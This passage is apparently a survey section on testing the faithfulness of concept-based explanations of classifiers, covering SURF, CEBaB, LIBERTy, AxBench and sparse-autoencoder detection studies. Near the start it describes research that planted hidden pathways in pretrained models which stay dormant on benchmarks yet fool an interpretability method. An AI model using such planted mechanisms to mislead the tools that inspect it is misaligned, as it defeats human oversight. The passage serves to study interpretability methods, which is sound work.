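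Their first objection is that nobody knows how to delete exactly one concept. Setting values to zero may leave part of the concept behind or damage others. The problem applies equally to text. In the example with (2.6, 0.8), two reasonable ways of removing the acting concept gave different hidden states, and nothing in the model determines which is correct.

Their second objection is that the altered input or hidden state may be unlike anything the model normally processes. A complicated model can behave unpredictably in such cases, so the change in its output may reveal little about how it handles real inputs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes one cause of this, hidden pathways, which are parts of the network that are inactive for natural hidden states but become active and affect the output when someone changes the state.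 Suppose a unit fires only if the first number in the hidden state falls below −2, which never happens with a real review. Subtracting a large vector could switch the unit on and flip the label.

Liu (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, showed that this can happen in language models. Liu planted hidden pathways in pretrained models that stayed inactive on every benchmark prompt, then applied distributed alignment search, which learns directions that produce an expected answer when their content is swapped. On a gender task, with one type of planted pathway present during training, 81% to 100% of the method's successes depended mainly on the planted pathways. The method still succeeded without access to the directions the model actually used.

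Because Liu planted the pathways, his results don't show how common they are in ordinary models. The results are most relevant to methods that search for concepts with large effects. HI-Concept does this through its causality loss, so it could in principle find hidden pathways too. Projecting along a direction chosen for other reasons doesn't involve a search for large effects.

### SURF's linear surrogate

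Kumar and Ahuja's alternative, SURF (Surrogate Faithfulness), leaves the hidden state unchanged. It uses a rule, called a surrogate, to turn the explanation back into class scores, then measures how far these are from the model's own scores. An explanation is completely faithful if the two sets of scores always match.

Reconstruction tests also use surrogates, but Kumar and Ahuja find them too complex. A reader who sees only the concepts and their importance can't do the calculations of ConceptSHAP's two-layer neural network, so the explanation gets credit for what the network computes. These surrogates also don't use the importance scores, so the result is the same even if those scores are completely wrong.

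SURF's surrogate simply multiplies each concept's strength by its importance for the class and adds up the results:

*ŷ*<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>k</sub> α<sub>i,k</sub> *p*<sub>i,k</sub>,

where *p*<sub>i,k</sub> is the strength of concept *k* for class *i* and α<sub>i,k</sub> is its importance. Suppose praise for the acting has a strength of 2 and an importance of 0.6 for "positive", and complaints about the plot have a strength of 1 and an importance of −0.4. The surrogate's score is 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8. If the model's own score is 1.1, the error is 0.3.

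SURF uses two measures: the average absolute error in the raw class scores, and half the sum of the absolute errors in the class probabilities, which is the same formula as the total variation distance. It uses both because each can miss something. If the model's scores are (2, 0) and the surrogate's are (1, −1), the probabilities are identical but the average score error is 1. The average score error gives the predicted class the same weight as every other class, and there may be a hundred of them.

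To check SURF, Kumar and Ahuja made explanations whose order of faithfulness they knew in advance. The perfect explanation used the weights of the model's last layer as concepts and importance scores. They randomised the importance scores, then the concepts as well. Each cell in the table gives the probability error, then the share of inputs for which the surrogate and the model chose the same class. ICE is a method for images that uses non-negative factorisation.

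| Explanation | SURF | ICE's reconstruction | ConceptSHAP's network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.000 / 100% | 0.000 / 100% | 0.865 / 9.0% |
| Random importance | 0.862 / 97.5% | 0.000 / 100% | 0.865 / 9.0% |
| Everything random | 0.883 / 1.3% | 0.882 / 3.3% | 0.125 / 97.6% |

Only SURF gave worse scores at each step. But the perfect explanation has exactly the form of SURF's surrogate, so SURF was almost certain to pass the first test. ConceptSHAP's network recovered only 9% of predictions from a perfect explanation, which suggests that its training failed. The check is still good evidence that ICE's test can't detect wrong importance scores.

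Recovery accuracy can be high even when the surrogate's probabilities are far off. In the second row, the surrogate chose the right class 97.5% of the time, although its probabilities were almost as wrong as those from a completely random explanation. This can also happen with two classes. If a model gives a review probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 and the reconstruction gives 0.55 and 0.45, the reconstruction still counts as correct under recovery accuracy.

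### SURF's results for seven methods

Kumar and Ahuja then compared seven latent methods on a classifier for photographs of 101 kinds of object, with five concepts per class.

| Method | How it finds concepts | Probability error | Same class as model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | Singular value decomposition | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| ConceptSHAP | Directions trained for completeness | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CRAFT | Repeated non-negative factorisation | 0.878 | 90.6% |
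| ICE | Non-negative factorisation | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| MCD | Several directions per concept | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | MCD on image segments | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | TopK units shared by all classes | 0.195 | 99.2% |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. Even the sparse autoencoder assigned nearly a fifth of the probability to the wrong classes on average. On a second task, estimating age from a photograph, its surrogate's estimates differed from the model's by an average of 3.67 years. As the number of concepts increased, MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily before levelling off, but CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE improved only slightly or got worse on at least one measure.

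One proposed reason for the poor results is that most of the methods find concepts separately for each class, so the concepts for one class describe images of other classes badly. The other is that most of the methods don't require their concepts to add up to the model's class scores.

A third reason may be that SURF uses importance scores in a way their designers didn't intend. ICE uses TCAV scores, CRAFT uses Sobol indices and ConceptSHAP uses Shapley values, but none of these should be multiplied by a concept's strength as if it were a weight. A TCAV score near 0 shows that a concept counts against a class, but TCAV scores and Sobol indices are never negative, so they can't act as negative weights in SURF's sum. For MCD, however, Kumar and Ahuja calculated importance from the classifier's own weights, which suits a linear surrogate. The large errors show that a reader can't add up the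 importance scores to get the prediction, but the concepts may still be right.

### What carries over to text classifiers

The objection to complex surrogates also applies to ConceptSHAP and HI-Concept, which use the same kind of two-layer network on text, so their recovery accuracy partly measures what that network can do. COCKATIEL may share CRAFT's weakness, since it also factorises each class separately and measures importance with Sobol indices, but nobody seems to have tested it with SURF.

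The objection about unnatural hidden states is much stronger for earlier layers than for the last linear layer. At the last layer, researchers can calculate exactly how much removing a direction changes each class score, however unnatural the resulting state is, and a single linear layer can't contain a hidden pathway. SURF applies only to this layer, as Kumar and Ahuja acknowledge. It can't replace removal tests at earlier layers because the rest of the model is not linear.

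SURF does not always fit even a classifier's final [CLS] vector. RoBERTa's standard classification head, for example, passes that vector through a layer with a non-linear step before the last linear layer. SURF would fit the output of that first layer, but not the [CLS] vector that Yu and colleagues changed.

The error figures shouldn't be applied to a sentiment classifier. It has two classes instead of 101, so concepts found for one class can badly describe only one other class. LACOAT also gives the reader a cluster without a strength or an importance for each class, so SURF has no values to add up. To test LACOAT, researchers still have to change the hidden state, or edit the texts to obtain reference effects for known concepts.

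## Testing explanations against known effects of concepts

Ablation can push a hidden state into a region that no real text would reach. Researchers avoid this problem by editing the text itself. They change one concept, such as the quality of the service in a restaurant review, hold the rest fixed and run the classifier on both versions. They then compare the change in the output with the change the explanation implied.

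### The individual causal concept effect

If *x* is a text in which a concept has the value *c*, and *x*<sub>c→c′</sub> is the same text with the value *c*′, the individual causal concept effect on a classifier *f* is

*f*(*x*<sub>c→c′</sub>) − *f*(*x*),

where *f* gives a probability for each class. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, use the toy review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", and one of their edits makes the waiter friendly. Here are made-up probabilities for the two versions, with an explanation's estimate of the effect.

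| | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rude waiter | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Friendly waiter | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Actual effect | −0.15 | −0.20 | +0.35 |
| Estimated effect | −0.10 | −0.10 | +0.20 |

Abraham and colleagues measure the error in three ways. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance between the two effects, which is √(0.05² + 0.10² + 0.15²) = 0.19. The cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) compares only their directions and is 0.003. The norm difference compares only their lengths, 0.43 and 0.24, and is 0.19. The explanation is right about which classes gain and lose but underestimates the size of the change by more than 40%.

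Averaging the individual effects over many texts gives the causal concept effect, the reference for global explanations. Researchers also use such effects to test language models' explanations of their own answers. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compares each concept's effect on a model's answers with how often the model's explanations name that concept as a cause.

### CEBaB's human-written edits

CEBaB was the first large benchmark of this kind for text. Abraham and colleagues started with 2,299 restaurant reviews and four concepts: food, service, ambiance and noise. Each concept is labelled positive, negative, or, if the review doesn't mention it, unknown. Crowdworkers edited the reviews to change one concept at a time, which brought the total to 15,089 texts. Five workers then labelled each concept in each text, and five gave the text an overall rating from one to five stars. For 99% of the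 edits, the majority label matched the goal of the edit.

These tests compare an explanation with a concept's effect on the model, which can differ from its effect on people. Changing the service from negative to positive raised human ratings by 0.98 stars on average, but raised the ratings predicted by a fine-tuned BERT by 1.42 stars. A faithful explanation of BERT should therefore give service more weight than people do.

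The table shows the errors for this BERT model. Lower is better in every column.

| Method | How it estimates the effect | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Subtracts one random set of probabilities from another | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Approx | Finds another review with the desired concept labels | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | Predicts the model's output from the concept labels | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
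| CONEXP | Compares average outputs for texts with each value | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| INLP | Erases the concept from the hidden state | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| CausaLM | Trains a second model to ignore the concept | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| TCAV | Takes the directional derivative | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | Calculates Shapley values | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |

Most methods failed to beat Approx, which was meant only as a simple baseline. S-Learner did better than Approx on L2 distance, and INLP did slightly better on direction.

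However, the methods didn't have the same information. Approx and S-Learner use the direction of the concept change and predicted labels for all four concepts, while TCAV and ConceptSHAP use neither. Better service and worse service have opposite effects, so a method can't estimate both correctly without the direction of the change. TCAV's cosine distance of 1.00, the same as for random guesses, may therefore result more from this set-up than from its concept vectors.

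### Matching and generated edits

Approx is a matching method, so it looks for an existing text to stand in for the edited one. For the review with the rude waiter, a match might be "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service". In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) compared matching with counterfactual generation, in which a language model edits the text. They told ChatGPT to change one concept and hold its confounders fixed. A confounder is a concept that influences both the changed concept and the text.

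On CEBaB, ChatGPT's edits had an average error of 0.30 across the five explained models and the three distances when the prompt included a few examples. The best matching method tested had an error of 0.52, and Approx had 0.58. Picking a random review with the right value for the changed concept gave an error of 0.66, so Approx, the baseline that beat most methods in 2022, was not much better than a random match.

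Averaging over ten edits or ten matches instead of one reduced the error for every method. Matching is less accurate than generation but up to 1,000 times faster.

*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) instead trains an explainer on pairs of original and edited texts. CEBaB's human-written edits provided 19,684 such pairs, but few other tasks have comparable data.

### How LIBERTy produces counterfactuals

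A human edit is only a guess at what the reviewer would have written after a better evening. CEBaB includes 176 pairs of edits that started from the same review with the same goal, and some of these pairs received different star ratings, though mostly by no more than one star. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, avoid this guesswork by controlling the whole process that produces the text:

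1. They draw a causal graph, with arrows from each concept to the concepts it influences. An equation sets each concept's value from the values of its causes plus random noise.
2. GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, writes a text from the concept values. It also receives a persona, with invented details about the writer, and a template that outlines the text. They set it to pick the most likely token each time, so that the same input should give the same text.
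3. To make a counterfactual, they set one concept to a new value and recalculate every concept that depends on it. The noise, persona and template stay the same, and GPT-4o writes the text again.

In the graph for job applications, for example, education depends on race, age and gender:

education = 0.4 × (race + age + gender) + noise,

rounded to a whole number from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate). Take a white woman aged 33 to 44 with a noise value of 0.1. The codes are 2 for white, 1 for her age group and 0 for female, so the sum is 0.4 × 3 + 0.1 = 1.3, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree. Changing her gender to male (1) gives 0.4 × 4 + 0.1 = 1.7, which rounds to 2, a master's degree. The counterfactual applicant is therefore a man with a master's degree.

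The reference effect of gender thus includes its effect through education. A CEBaB-style edit would change the gender but not the degree, so the two benchmarks measure different effects whenever one concept influences another.

LIBERTy has three datasets, each with three classes and texts of 310 to 350 words on average.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Concepts | Counterfactual pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
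| Interviews with nurses | No, verbal or physical violence at work | Gender, age, race, tenure, licence, department, seniority | 1,317 |
| Posts on a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | Seven symptoms, including dizziness and fever | 932 |
| Personal statements for job applications | The applicant's quality | Gender, race, age, education, socioeconomic status, work experience, volunteering, certificates | 998 |

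Toker and colleagues explained five models. They fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3, T5 and a small Qwen-2.5 model on each task, and only prompted Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o.

### Error distance and order-faithfulness

Toker and colleagues define error distance as the average of the L2 distance, the cosine distance and the norm difference. For the friendly waiter, the error distance is (0.19 + 0.003 + 0.19) / 3 = 0.13.

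Many explanations give importance scores on their own scales, so comparing their size with a change in probability is unfair. Gat and colleagues therefore proposed order-faithfulness, which requires an explanation to rank one change above another only if the first change's true effect is larger. LIBERTy scores this over pairs of concept changes by counting how often the difference between their effects has the same sign as the difference between the explanation's estimates.

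Suppose a second edit to the restaurant review adds praise for the music:

| | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual effect of friendly waiter | −0.15 | −0.20 | +0.35 |
| Actual effect of good music | −0.10 | −0.05 | +0.15 |
| Difference | −0.05 | −0.15 | +0.20 |
| Estimated effect of friendly waiter | −0.10 | −0.10 | +0.20 |
| Estimated effect of good music | −0.12 | −0.02 | +0.14 |
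| Difference | +0.02 | −0.08 | +0.06 |

The signs of the two differences agree for two of the three classes, so the order-faithfulness is 0.67. Guessing would score 0.5 on average if there are no ties.

Gat and colleagues proved that methods based on approximate counterfactuals are order-faithful on average, while any method that uses only observed data can fail if there is a hidden confounder. The first result assumes that the approximate counterfactuals produce the right prediction on average, which real ones may not do.

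### Results by family of methods

The first two columns of results are averages over the three datasets and five models. The last column shows how often global explanations of the three fine-tuned models rank a pair of concepts in the right order of importance, averaged from the published results.

| Method | Family | Error distance | Order-faithfulness | Concept pairs in right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
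| Fine-tuned encoder | Matching | 0.34 | 0.74 | 87% |
| ConVecs | Matching | 0.44 | 0.69 | 86% |
| Approx | Matching | 0.45 | 0.69 | 80% |
| Sentence embeddings | Matching | 0.49 | 0.65 | 68% |
| Encoder without fine-tuning | Matching | 0.51 | 0.64 | 65% |
| Edits by Gemini 1.5 Pro | Counterfactual generation | 0.55 | 0.49 | 58% |
| LEACE (medical posts only) | Linear erasure | 0.65 | 0.46 | 62% |
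| ConceptSHAP | Concept attribution | – | – | 41% |

ConVecs compares texts by their predicted probabilities for every concept, whereas Approx requires the predicted values to match. LEACE removes everything about a concept that a linear classifier could detect in the hidden state, while changing the rest as little as possible. Toker and colleagues then compare the model's predictions before and after this removal. They used LEACE only for symptoms, which can be absent, because it makes no sense to erase a concept like an applicant's age.

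On the same medical posts and the same three fine-tuned models, LEACE had an error of 0.65, compared with 0.59 for generated edits and 0.29 for matching with a fine-tuned encoder. ConceptSHAP provided only global explanations, and its rankings were no better than random.

### Why the fine-tuned encoder did best

All the matching methods look for texts that already have the new value of the concept and average over the three best matches. They differ in which texts they treat as similar. The best method uses hidden states from a DeBERTa model that Toker and colleagues fine-tuned to predict the class. Fine-tuning makes a model represent what matters for the task, so two applicants with similar qualifications have similar hidden states even if their hobbies differ. Without fine-tuning, the same kind of encoder had an error of 0.51 instead of 0.34.

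Part of the lead comes from the encoder being similar to one of the explained models, which is also a DeBERTa fine-tuned on the task. The error for that model was 0.16, compared with 0.39 for Qwen and 0.48 for GPT-4o. But without that model, the average error was 0.39, still lower than 0.46 for ConVecs.

Generated edits did better than matching on CEBaB but worse on LIBERTy. Toker and colleagues argue that language models are good at imitating human edits, which CEBaB uses as its reference, but have no access to the mechanism that produced LIBERTy's texts. This makes sense for gender and education, since Gemini couldn't work out the invented equation from a personal statement.

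It doesn't explain the results on the medical posts, though. Five of the seven symptoms influence no other concept, so there is little causal structure to account for, yet generated edits had their highest error on this dataset (0.67). Their order-faithfulness for Llama was 0.10, far worse than guessing. Ties are the likely reason. If Gemini's edits leave Llama's output unchanged, the estimated difference is zero and can't match the sign of the true difference. GPT-4o also rewrites the whole post for each counterfactual, which may change the prediction in ways that a small edit would not.

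The prompt seems to matter less. Toker and colleagues chose one that specified which concepts Gemini should hold fixed and which might change as a result. They describe it as the best of four, but in their results a prompt that only listed all the concepts had a slightly lower error (0.54 versus 0.57).

### GPT-4o's low sensitivity to demographic concepts

Researchers can also use LIBERTy to study the models themselves. Toker and colleagues measure a model's sensitivity to a concept by summing the absolute changes in the class probabilities, which gives a number from 0 to 2. The "true effect" is how much the class itself changes according to the equations.

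| Dataset | Concept | GPT-4o | Fine-tuned Qwen | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job applications | Gender | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Job applications | Race | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Job applications | Age | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Job applications | Certificates | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Nurse interviews | Gender | 0.59 | 1.31 | 1.27 |
| Nurse interviews | Race | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Nurse interviews | Age | 0.30 | 1.05 | 1.15 |
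| Nurse interviews | Tenure | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Gender and age affected GPT-4o's predictions less than those of the fine-tuned Qwen model. Toker and colleagues believe this is because GPT-4o was trained to reduce such biases. The evidence for this is weak, because certificates and tenure, which are not demographic, also had relatively little effect on GPT-4o's predictions. GPT-4o had not been given data from these equations, so there was no reason to expect it to reproduce their effects. In the nurse interviews, however, race affected its predictions more than the equations would justify.

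### What the reference effects depend on

GPT-4o wrote all of LIBERTy's texts, and people may express the same concepts less directly. In one interview, the nurse answers a question about gender with "Sure, I'm male." Thirteen annotators found 94% of the intended concept values across the texts they checked, but only 85% in the job applications. They rated the plausibility of the counterfactuals 4.4 out of 5.

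Rewriting the whole text can also change details that should have stayed the same. In a published example, a nurse's gender and department change but the licence doesn't. The original nurse first trained for a higher licence, while the counterfactual nurse trained for the current one from the start. Any influence this difference in training has on the prediction is included in the reference effect.

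The reference effects also hold only for the assumed graph. Without the arrow from gender to education, for example, the counterfactual applicant would keep her bachelor's degree and the effect of gender would be different. A method that does well on one graph might therefore do worse on another. Toker and colleagues argue that the graph need not match the real world, because a faithful explanation should describe the model, whatever it has learned. This is a good answer to the objection that the job-application graph is unrealistic, but it doesn't show that a method's results would carry over to other graphs.

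Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, try to discover the graph instead of assuming it. They prompt a language model to propose concepts that distinguish its predicted classes and to judge which classes each concept supports in a text. The model then edits the texts step by step, and an algorithm infers a graph from the results. They tried this on data that include LIBERTy's medical posts. No correct graph exists for comparison, so they test whether the inferred graph is stable and predicts the model's behaviour. The same model proposes the concepts, labels them and writes the edits, so its errors could be correlated.

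### Why neither benchmark scores latent methods

Neither CEBaB nor LIBERTy tested a latent method. ConceptSHAP normally finds its own directions, but both benchmarks applied it to concepts defined in advance, and LIBERTy gave it concept vectors from TCAV. Toker and colleagues mention LACOAT only in their review of earlier work, where they list it with concept bottleneck models.

The main obstacle is that the reference effects belong to named concepts. Scoring a sparse autoencoder on "rude service" takes labelled examples to decide which unit represents that concept. Suppose removing complaints about rude service raises the probability of a positive prediction by 0.30, and the best match, unit 7, is active on only half of the complaints. If removing the unit raises the probability by 0.30 on those texts and has no effect on the others, the average is 0.15. The autoencoder would seem to underestimate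 the effect by half, even if unit 12 covers the remaining complaints perfectly.

Training a linear classifier on all the units avoids having to choose a single one. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) does this for systems that grade spoken language. But the labels determine the classifier's direction, so the result is a supervised concept vector built from latent units.

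Matching units to labels by correlation can also select the wrong unit to remove. Menon and Krueger (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained sparse autoencoders on models of artificial languages with known grammars. They found that units that correlated with a feature of the input did not always affect the model's computation. Le Bail and colleagues' ablation results for ClassifSAE don't show whether the right unit was removed, because they don't compare the effect of removing a unit with a known effect of the concept.

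Gao and Chen (2024) came closest to testing latent concepts on CEBaB. They hid the labels of one or two of the four concepts, which distorts the estimates for the others. If good food and good service usually go together and only food is labelled, the estimated effect of food includes the effect of service. Their method, *MCCE*, takes the classifier's [CLS] vectors, removes what the labelled concepts predict linearly, and uses the remainder as unnamed "pseudo-concepts". With two concepts hidden, its L2 error for BERT was 1.02, compared with 1.29 for S-Learner, which has no pseudo-concepts. The [CLS] vectors therefore contained useful information about the missing concepts, but the test scored only the effects of the labelled ones.

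Limited access to a model also restricts which explanation methods can be tested on it. Generating or matching counterfactuals requires only the explained model's outputs, so Toker and colleagues could use both methods for GPT-4o. Latent methods need hidden states. LEACE and ConceptSHAP do too, and Toker and colleagues ran these two only on the three fine-tuned models.

For open models, it should be possible to test a whole set of latent concepts without naming any of them. One could use the concepts to reconstruct the hidden states of both texts in a counterfactual pair, run the rest of the classifier on each reconstruction, and compare the change in output with the reference effect. If the change disappears in the reconstruction, the latent concepts have missed something the model uses. This test would not show which unit stands for rude service, but it would need no concept labels beyond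 those used to make the pairs.

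## Supervised and latent concepts compared directly

Few studies test supervised and latent concepts side by side, and most of these measure detection, which is how well a concept's activation separates texts that contain the concept from texts that don't. Good detection doesn't show that a model used the concept to make its prediction. For example, a film-review classifier's hidden states may well reveal whether a review mentions a child actor, because the model has read those words, even if the predicted label would be the same without them. Researchers need removal tests or edited texts like LIBERTy's to show that the model used the concept.

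### One labelled concept against 100 random ones

Li and colleagues compared three kinds of concept in a middle layer of Pythia-70M, using their measures of faithfulness and readability. The latent concepts were 100 random sparse autoencoder units and 100 random neurons. For the supervised concept, they trained a linear classifier to separate harmful questions from random texts and used the classifier's direction as the concept, as in TCAV.

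TCAV did best on all the measures compared, followed by autoencoder units and then neurons. Their human ratings were closer together because raters mostly gave scores between 2 and 4 out of 5. The strongest words for the supervised concept include "fraudulent", "violence" and "stealing", and activating it makes "illegal" and "conspiracy" more likely in the output. Even one of the better neurons had "gap", "going", "3" and "maybe" among its strongest words.

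The advantage of autoencoder units over neurons is based on 100 random concepts of each kind, so it is fairly solid for this model. TCAV's lead is based on a single concept. Li and colleagues chose a subject that people already find meaningful and supplied examples that obviously share it, whereas the 100 units were selected at random.

An average also doesn't show how readable the best units are. Suppose 20 of the 100 units have a readability of 0.8 and the other 80 have 0.3, so the average is 0.4. A supervised concept with a readability of 0.6 would score above the average, although a fifth of the units are more readable. The real units also varied widely in readability, from the clear compass unit to the one that responds to "carbohydrates" and "musician".

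The comparison shows that a unit picked at random is likely to be worse than a well-chosen labelled concept, which matters to anyone who plans to read through an autoencoder's units one by one. But it can't show whether labels or an autoencoder give the better vector for the same concept. The faithfulness scores have a similar problem, because harmful questions differ from random texts in many ways, and removing such a broad difference probably changes the output more than removing a narrow concept does.

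### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on the same concepts. It used two layers from each of two general language models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and sampled 500 concepts for each test. The concepts came from a public list of descriptions of autoencoder units, so every concept had a unit that was supposed to represent it.

For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses containing the concept, and Gemma wrote 72 ordinary responses without being told about it. The supervised methods were trained on these 144 texts. The test used about 72 other texts, including hard negatives, which contain a related word in a different sense. For a concept about rivers, a hard negative might use "bank" to mean a financial institution.

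The detection score is AUROC, the chance that a random text with the concept gets a higher activation than a random text without it. Suppose two texts with the concept have activations of 0.9 and 0.6, and two without it have activations of 0.7 and 0.2. The text with the concept has the higher activation in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

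| Method | How it uses the 144 labelled texts | Average AUROC | Range over four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | To calculate a vector | 0.942 | 0.921–0.955 |
| Linear classifier | To train a vector | 0.940 | 0.933–0.946 |
| ReFT-r1 | To train a vector for detection and steering | 0.938 | 0.869–0.966 |
| Asking a language model | Not at all | 0.929 | 0.910–0.943 |
| Autoencoder unit chosen with labels | To choose the unit | 0.917 | 0.907–0.924 |
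| Word counts | To train a classifier | 0.914 | 0.904–0.931 |
| Autoencoder unit with the matching description | Not at all | 0.695 | 0.631–0.755 |

The top three methods did not differ significantly. The unmodified autoencoder units did far worse, even though the list of concepts came from descriptions of those units. Wu and colleagues also tested the methods on data where only about 1% of the texts contained the concept, as is more typical of real text, and the ranking changed little.

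### Poor concepts or poor selection

Using labels to choose units raised the autoencoders' score from 0.695 to 0.917, which closes 90% of the gap to difference in means. No selection method could have done this if the autoencoders had no unit for most of these concepts, so most of the gap seems to come from choosing the wrong units based on their descriptions. Wu and colleagues also partly blame the descriptions, which they say tend to cover single words and miss more abstract ideas.

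A unit can identify a concept accurately but have a bad description. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a unit in Gemma-2-9B that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989. Its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so a search of the descriptions for Italy would have missed it.

The selected units may not represent the concepts well, for two reasons. First, a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914, almost the same as the selected units, so a unit could do well in this test by responding to a few typical words. Second, GPT-4o-mini wrote all the positive training texts and Gemma wrote all the negative ones, so the selection may sometimes have favoured a unit that responds to GPT-4o-mini's style. The hard negatives should reveal such a unit, since GPT-4o-mini also wrote those, but they were only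 part of the test.

Some units are also too narrow. Kantamneni and colleagues studied one that detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. When they translated the sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64 because the unit doesn't respond to the French phrase at all. Selecting units more carefully would not turn this one into a general concept of living rooms.

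Using labels to select latent concepts also removes much of the practical advantage of a latent method. Someone with 144 labelled texts for a concept can subtract two averages and get a slightly better detector without training an autoencoder.

### Detection on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues tested autoencoders under more favorable conditions by combining up to 128 units per concept and using labels to select them. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline was on the front page or whether a tweet is happy. They then compared classifiers that used Gemma-2-9B's raw hidden states with classifiers that used the autoencoder units.

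For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and recorded its AUROC on separate test data. They did this once with only the raw-state methods and once with the autoencoder classifiers added. The autoencoder classifiers were selected on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding them slightly lowered the average test AUROC. The autoencoder classifiers also didn't help with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong training labels, and they often did worse than ordinary logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts.

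Poor selection can't fully explain these results. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), who defend autoencoders, suggest in *Position* that the units lose some information. An autoencoder calculates its units from the hidden state, so they can't contain more information about a concept than the hidden state does, and they usually contain less. The units also didn't make the information easier to learn from a handful of examples, which they could have done despite the loss.

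Results also depend on how a method combines the tokens of a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues gave both kinds of classifier only the last token, the autoencoder classifiers won on 2.2% of datasets. Taking each autoencoder unit's strongest activation over the whole text raised this to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when the raw-state classifiers could also use the whole text, so more than half of the apparent improvement came from limiting the baseline to the last token.

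Labelled vectors also benefit from focusing on the tokens that activate them most strongly. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) observed that in a passage labelled as joyful, a few tokens activate the joy vector strongly, while many others activate it no more than tokens in unrelated texts. They therefore counted a concept as present only if at least one token passed a high threshold. The table shows F1 scores for labelled vectors in an 11-billion-parameter Llama model.

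| Dataset | Average over tokens | Whole-text vector | Strongest tokens only | Asking a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| El Capitan | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| GoEmotions | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

In AxBench, asking a language model worked nearly as well as using labelled vectors, but here it worked much worse. AxBench's texts were written to contain a given concept, which probably made the concept obvious to any reader.

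### Better training for autoencoders

Newer training methods have improved autoencoders but so far haven't clearly improved detection. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight designs released between 2023 and 2024 and found that newer ones tended to do slightly better at detection, but the trend was not statistically significant.

*Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) showed that, under certain assumptions, a hidden state is approximately a weighted sum of the logarithms of concept probabilities. Based on this result, its method, ConCA, estimates these logarithms without labels. A value of 0 corresponds to a probability of 1, so it means that a concept is certainly present, whereas in an ordinary autoencoder it means that the unit is inactive. ConCA therefore converts its values to something close to probabilities before encouraging most of them to be small.

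The evaluation of ConCA used pairs of texts that differ in a single concept, and a supervised classifier trained for each concept. The best version of ConCA had a correlation of about 0.7 to 0.8 with these classifiers, compared with about 0.6 to 0.7 for ordinary autoencoders. ConCA therefore matches supervised concepts more closely, but the test treats the supervised classifier as correct, so it could never show that a latent concept is better than the classifier.

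ConCA often outperformed ordinary autoencoders on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets, with at most 128 training examples each, but the differences were not statistically significant. It outperformed them more consistently on eight datasets where the test texts differed from the training texts.

*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested another training objective on 113 labelled tasks, using one pair of closely matched autoencoders for a Pythia model. With five units per task, the new objective lowered AUROC by 0.004 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.007), a difference too small to matter in practice.

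### Autoencoder units as a text detector

The most favourable recent result for autoencoders comes from Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B on 610,000 documents to distinguish human from AI-written text, then trained autoencoders on its hidden states and had a language model describe each unit. They kept only units whose descriptions predicted their activations with a correlation of at least 0.7, and trained a linear classifier on those units.

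They also built a version from the original Gemma-2-2B, which had not been fine-tuned as a detector. The table gives AUROC on held-out text similar to the training data and on three sets of less similar text.

| Classifier | Familiar text | COLING, first test set | COLING, second test set | RAID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar and style features | 0.819 | 0.801 | 0.777 | 0.775 |
| Fine-tuned detector | 0.998 | 0.925 | 0.856 | 0.936 |
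| Units from the fine-tuned detector | 0.992 | 0.911 | 0.824 | 0.920 |
| Units from the original Gemma | 0.969 | 0.968 | 0.953 | 0.945 |

The last row shows that a classifier based on readable latent concepts can do better on unfamiliar text than an ordinary neural classifier. However, the autoencoder may not be the reason. Fine-tuning might have made Gemma rely on patterns specific to the training data, a problem the original model would not have. The main comparison omits a linear classifier trained directly on the original model's hidden states, the baseline that usually performed best in Kantamneni and colleagues' tests.

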